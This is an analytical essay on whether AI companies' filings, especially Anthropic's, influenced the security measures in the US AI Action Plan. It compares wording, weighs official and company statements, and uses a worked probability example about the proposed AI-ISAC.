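A new administration may drop its predecessor's policies. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, on conditions that included lab security. Trump revoked that order on the day he released the plan. A filing can therefore matter even when the idea is old, because companies can use it to tell new officials that they want to keep the idea.

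The main security items each have more than one possible origin:

| Item in the plan | Who asked for something similar | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Anthropic; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | ISACs in other industries; federal guidance on sharing information about attacks on AI |
| Help for labs against hackers and insiders | Anthropic; OpenAI; both research groups | The October 2024 memorandum |
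| Standards for military and intelligence data centres | Anthropic and both research groups, for commercial labs | RAND's security levels; Biden's conditions for building on federal land |
| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | Anthropic; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | The agencies' existing assessments |
| Checks on where advanced chips are | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Published research; a Senate bill of May 2025 |

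### Shared words

Wording that appears in both a filing and the plan may show that the drafters copied the filing, but it may also come from a third document. OpenAI's Lehane opened his filing with a passage from Trump's January order that lists the aims of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy quoted the same aims from the order, as does the start of the plan.

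The name "Center of Excellence" can also mislead, because the research group and the plan use it for different things. The group proposed a center within NIST to test models, write standards and advise other agencies. The "AI Centers of Excellence" in AGORA's copy of the plan would be places around the country where companies and researchers try out AI tools. Officials have used the name for all sorts of offices.

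The comparison is more even for the item on foreign intelligence. The plan's instruction to "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence is close to Anthropic's request to make collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI development a top priority. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the Director of National Intelligence to assess rivals' talent, computing resources and leaders' intentions, and to report the findings to the White House and Congress. The plan includes neither that list nor the reports to Congress. On wording alone, Anthropic is the more likely source, but any official writing about this subject would probably have used the same verbs.

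The government also influenced the companies. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Platformer found the word "safety" once each in the OpenAI and Google filings and not at all in Meta's. Anthropic used it only in the name of the AI Safety Institute, and framed its concerns about dangerous models as national security matters. If companies wrote what they expected the White House to like, some of their requests would have resembled the plan even if nobody drafting the plan had read them.

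### What the drafters and the companies said

A drafter could settle where a security item came from by naming the filing that gave him the idea. The early official statements were much more general, and show that officials valued the consultation but not what they took from it. When OSTP published the comments in April 2025, the White House said that their "huge volume" reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. Lima-Strong reported that Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director, had called the consultation a "first step" towards American dominance in AI.

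Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, joined OSTP in April, after the consultation had closed, so he could draw on the comments from his first day. He also brought opinions of his own. In October 2024 he had co-written an article in *Time* that urged frontier developers to disclose more about their models' dangerous abilities and their safety plans. Anthropic favoured similar disclosure, and in July it said it would have liked the plan to do more on the subject. The plan still did not require such disclosure, perhaps because other officials had to approve the text.

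Kratsios, who ran OSTP, testified at a Senate hearing on the plan on 10 September 2025. The record, the U.S. Senate's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), also lists his replies to written questions from five senators. Such testimony is better evidence of the administration's goals than of where it found its ideas, because an official defending the president's plan has little reason to tell senators that a paragraph came from a company.

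The companies had the opposite incentive, because lobbying teams like to show results. On the day the plan came out, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations "reflect" its response to the consultation. Its examples included faster permits for data centres and power, easier federal purchasing, computing resources for researchers, and CAISI's testing work. It also welcomed "security coordination", which might refer to the AI-ISAC, the item on protecting labs from spies, or the data centre standards, but it didn't mention any of these by name.

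Elsewhere, Anthropic was mostly careful to say that it agreed with the plan without claiming credit for it. It called the plan "consistent with" its filing and "closely aligned" with its priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology was also pleased that the plan included many of the issues it had raised. Both can be right that the plan resembles what they filed, but neither statement shows that their filings influenced it.

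Other reactions are even less useful here. The day after the plan's release, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected industry praise, including Jensen Huang's remark that Trump was America's unique advantage. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Meta sponsored, the company's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, later praised the plan for removing obstacles to energy investment and data access.

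### Testing the AI-ISAC

The AI-ISAC seems to be the plan's security item most likely to have been inspired by a lab, because Anthropic asked for channels modelled on ISACs. The other filings described here contain no match as close. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted a similar exchange of information but never used the term ISAC.

However, Homeland Security could easily have had the idea on its own. It had worked with ISACs for two decades. In January 2025, after exercises with AI companies, its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, had launched its own scheme for reporting such attacks in October 2024. An ISAC would have been a natural permanent home for this work.

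If the AI-ISAC came from Anthropic's filing, the plan kept little of the request beyond the type of organisation. The plan's centre is meant mainly for critical infrastructure and has no classified channel to the intelligence agencies. In both respects it is closer to CISA's existing work.

Some invented numbers show how little the match should move an estimate. Suppose someone begins by giving a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic's filing caused the item. If it did, the filing was certain to contain a similar request. If it didn't, there was still perhaps an even chance of one, because ISACs are such a familiar solution. The chance that the filing was the cause is then:

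0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33 per cent

If the plan had contained a term that Anthropic had made up, with only a 2 per cent chance of a coincidence, the same calculation would give about 93 per cent. Such a match would be strong evidence. The match on "ISAC" is weaker evidence because the term is common.

The size of the consultation weakens the evidence further. If each of the 755 organisations made ten requests, there would be 7,550 requests, more than 80 for each of the plan's 90 or so actions. Almost any action would resemble something that somebody had asked for. A company that lists its matches after reading the plan also leaves out the requests that failed. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both asked for faster clearances and did not get them.

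A match between a filing and the plan shows that the company and the administration wanted compatible things, and that the drafters could have seen the request before they wrote, but it doesn't show that the item would have been missing without the filing. The lack of a match also proves little, since companies can persuade officials in meetings too. In the case of the AI-ISAC, Anthropic most likely supported an idea the government already knew. Its filing may have helped the idea survive the change of president, but officials probably designed the centre around their own needs.

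Drafts of the plan and emails between the people who wrote it could show much more. OSTP is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a researcher can ask for them, but the law lets agencies withhold documents less than 25 years old that reveal their internal deliberations. The act does not cover the National Security Council, whose head also signed the plan. Anyone can already search the published comments for "ISAC", which would at least show how many others had the same idea.
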